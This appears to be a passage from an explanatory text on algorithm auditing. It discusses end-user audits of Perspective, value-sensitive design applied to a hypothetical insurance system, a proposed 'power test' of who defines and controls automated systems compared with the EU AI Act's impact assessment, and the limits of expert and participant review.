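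Michelle Lam and colleagues designed a more systematic method for their 2022 paper "End-User Audits". A participant rates a small number of online comments, and a tool uses those ratings to predict how the same person would rate many more. It then shows where the person would probably disagree with Perspective, Google's software for detecting toxic comments. The participant investigates these disagreements and writes a report.

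Seventeen people without technical backgrounds looked for problems in Perspective, which scores online comments for toxicity. They found some that formal audits had already identified and others that had received little attention. For example, Perspective missed veiled forms of hate that reinforce stigma, and it flagged slurs that members of the targeted groups now use for themselves. Recognising a reclaimed slur requires knowing who is speaking and to whom, which a list of offensive words doesn't show. But nobody knows how many problems the participants missed, and another user might disagree with their ratings.

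The 2026 review by Deng and colleagues found that since 2023 more companies have involved users in testing and auditing, and have collected users' reports of failures. Most of this happens after a team has settled the main features, and often through intermediaries such as user researchers. A user consulted at that stage can report a bad result but has little chance of changing what the system is for.

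### Negotiating the design of an insurance system

Value-sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and others have developed since the 1990s, brings people in earlier. *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* (Simon, Wong and Rieder, 2020) describes its three kinds of investigation, which designers repeat as the work goes on. *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues, 2022) includes a hypothetical system that illustrates what these investigations might involve. The system accepts or refuses life insurance applications using the applicant's medical information, employment, insurance history and relatives' illnesses.

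In the conceptual investigation, designers ask which values are at stake and who is affected, including people who will never use the system. For example, the insurer may hold facts about the health of the applicant's relatives, although they never applied, and some of them may depend on the payout.

In the empirical investigation, designers use interviews, surveys and observation to learn what people value and how they behave, which can differ. The insurer's staff might say they review every refusal carefully, but designers might see them approve most refusals in a few seconds.

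In the technical investigation, designers study which values a design helps or hinders, and build features to support the values they have chosen. For example, if applicants need to challenge mistakes, the system has to store the information that led to each refusal.

Research on fair machine learning generally starts from an existing metric. Simon and colleagues also report a concern that this research focuses on bias already present in society and neglects bias from technical choices or later use. Designers of insurance software might find, for example, that a rule about family illness was reasonable until a new treatment made the illness less deadly.

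Yurrita and colleagues turn the general idea into five steps. A team chooses values, breaks them into criteria, decides what would show that the system meets each criterion, identifies the stakeholders and chooses how to inform them. The framework arranges 11 values in a circle, with related values side by side and competing ones opposite. Privacy sits opposite explainability, for example. Some methods explain a refusal by comparing the applicant with people in the training data, which could reveal those people's medical details.

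The developers, an outside audit team, experts in medicine and insurance, and applicants would discuss this conflict. Developers and auditors could use a tool that shows how an applicant would have had to differ to be accepted. Applicants would get plainer answers to questions such as "Why not?", along with icons or a dashboard showing how the insurer uses their data.

The framework covers how to inform these groups in more detail than what happens if they disagree. It lists the domain experts' aims as gaining knowledge, trusting the model and acting on its output. But a doctor who thinks a relative's illness poorly predicts the applicant's risk has something to teach the developers, and may have good reason not to trust the model. Yurrita and colleagues accept that tailored information doesn't by itself resolve conflicts between values. They also say that the framework's validity is still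 to be tested, and the insurance example is imaginary, so no real applicants or doctors negotiated.

### Who chose the objective?

Even a well-run consultation may begin after an organisation has decided what its software will do. In August 2026, Ragnedda and Ruiu proposed that audits include a "power test" made up of four questions:

1. **Who defined the problem?** The audit would name whoever chose the objective, the alternatives they considered and the proxies they used, and say what would happen without automation.
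2. **Who controls the system?** It would disclose who owns the data, model and computing infrastructure. Contracts with public bodies should guarantee access for independent testing, and should say whether the body can change supplier without losing essential data.
3. **Who benefits, and who bears the errors?** A system can save an agency money by passing work on to the public, as Robodebt did when it made people search for old payslips.
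4. **Who can contest a decision?** People should be able to correct their data, reach a responsible human and get a timely remedy. Affected communities should also have a say in the objective before launch.

Ragnedda and Ruiu worry about what they call bias laundering, in which a political choice is turned into a technical target, passes an audit, and gains authority with the public because it passed. They would add questions to existing procedures without creating a new regulator.

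The European Union's AI Act requires some organizations to carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk AI system. The requirement applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance.

| Question in the power test | What the European assessment requires |
|---|---|
| Who defined the problem? | A description of how the organisation will use the system, but no account of who chose the objective or what the alternatives were |
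| Who controls the system? | A description of human oversight, but nothing on ownership or the supplier's contract |
| Who benefits, and who bears the errors? | The groups likely to be affected and the specific risks of harm to them, but not who gains |
| Who can contest a decision? | Arrangements for complaints and for action if the risks materialise, but no right for affected people to help set the objective |

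The Act encourages organisations to involve affected groups "where appropriate", but Ragnedda and Ruiu would require this for important public uses. Even so, the European assessment covers more than New York City's bias audits, which focus mainly on selection rates.

However, it would miss some software that has caused trouble. The Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written by people, so it would probably exclude the apprenticeship program and a simple averaging rule like Robodebt's. A private employer that used a learned model to select apprentices would be using a high-risk system, but would not normally have to carry out this assessment.

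The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to delay the rules for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring, credit and public benefits until 2 December 2027 at the latest. Ragnedda and Ruiu report that a political agreement has since postponed the relevant requirements while standards and guidance are completed. They suggest using the extra time to improve the assessment.

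The power test is only a proposal. To answer its first question, the makers of the US health-care algorithm would have had to justify predicting cost, but they had a respectable answer. The question helps an auditor decide where to look, but someone has to know enough to doubt the answer.

### Experts and participants have blind spots too

People who know a field well can stop noticing its assumptions, which an outsider may still question. Actuaries had judged health-care algorithms by how well they predicted cost. A patient group objected to the five-year limit in the liver score before the scheme began. In *Mapping Value(s) in AI*, Rieder, Gordon and Sileno (2023) argue that values are also embedded in engineering traditions, such as shared ideas about what makes a good recommendation on a site like YouTube. They add that even the source code would leave much unexplained, including why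 the designers made their decisions.

Bringing in several kinds of expert helps only if they understand each other. *This Thing Called Fairness* (Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues, 2019) shows that lawyers, social scientists and computer scientists use the word "fairness" for different things. The paper attributes part of the dispute over COMPAS to people being unclear about how they were assessing fairness. A statistician might call the apprenticeship program unfair because it selects fewer women, while a lawyer calls it fair because the employer can justify the penalty. They could agree on every fact and still think they were contradicting each other. The paper offers dimensions for comparing such definitions, which can show people what they disagree about without deciding who is right.

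The problem for affected people is getting heard. According to the 2026 review, companies struggle to recruit people from marginalised groups, and managers are often reluctant to show unfinished features to outsiders. Those who do take part may be unrepresentative. Parents of newborns, for example, are among the least likely to attend an evening workshop about career gaps. Organisations can also listen and change nothing, as happened with the objection to the liver score's limit.

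Human review is also slow. Deng and colleagues found in their review that domain experts are expensive and often unavailable when a team needs them, and that privacy rules can stop developers from showing medical data to doctors. If an expert spent half a day on each of the 1,746 positions in the pymetrics study, the work would take 873 days. A computer can calculate the impact ratios in minutes and show the expert which positions to examine first.

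Reviewers can also be inconsistent or leave bias uncorrected. People who judged an AI-generated list of risks agreed only weakly with each other, and doctors who reviewed the health-care algorithm's scores did little to correct its racial disparity. Averaging several reviewers' answers may help with a factual estimate, but if two recruiters disagree about whether an employer should overlook career gaps, an average would only hide the disagreement.

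### Which division of work has been tested?

Lam's experiment is the clearest test of people and software working together. Participants supplied the judgements, the tool extended them to thousands of comments, and participants then decided which disagreements mattered. This process revealed neglected problems. However, the experiment dealt with offensive language, which many people can judge from experience, and it did not compare the participants with specialists.

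The experiment by Cowgill and colleagues tested a cheaper arrangement, in which experts write down their advice and engineers apply it. This worked for engineers who understood the guide, but most did not follow it, and the group as a whole wrote worse programs than engineers who had received only the reminder. Companies that rely on written guidance to fix fairness problems should probably expect similar results.

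Researchers have also compared trained people with the tools that apply GenderMag's rules to screens. The tools did well, but only on the kinds of user the method already described.

Practitioners most often ask for a toolkit with a domain expert at hand, but this arrangement seems not to have been tested in a comparable way. Researchers could repeat the tutoring task and give half of the teams an experienced Portuguese teacher. They could then count how many teams in each half noticed a proxy, questioned the target variable or raised a false alarm, and record how many hours the teacher spent helping.
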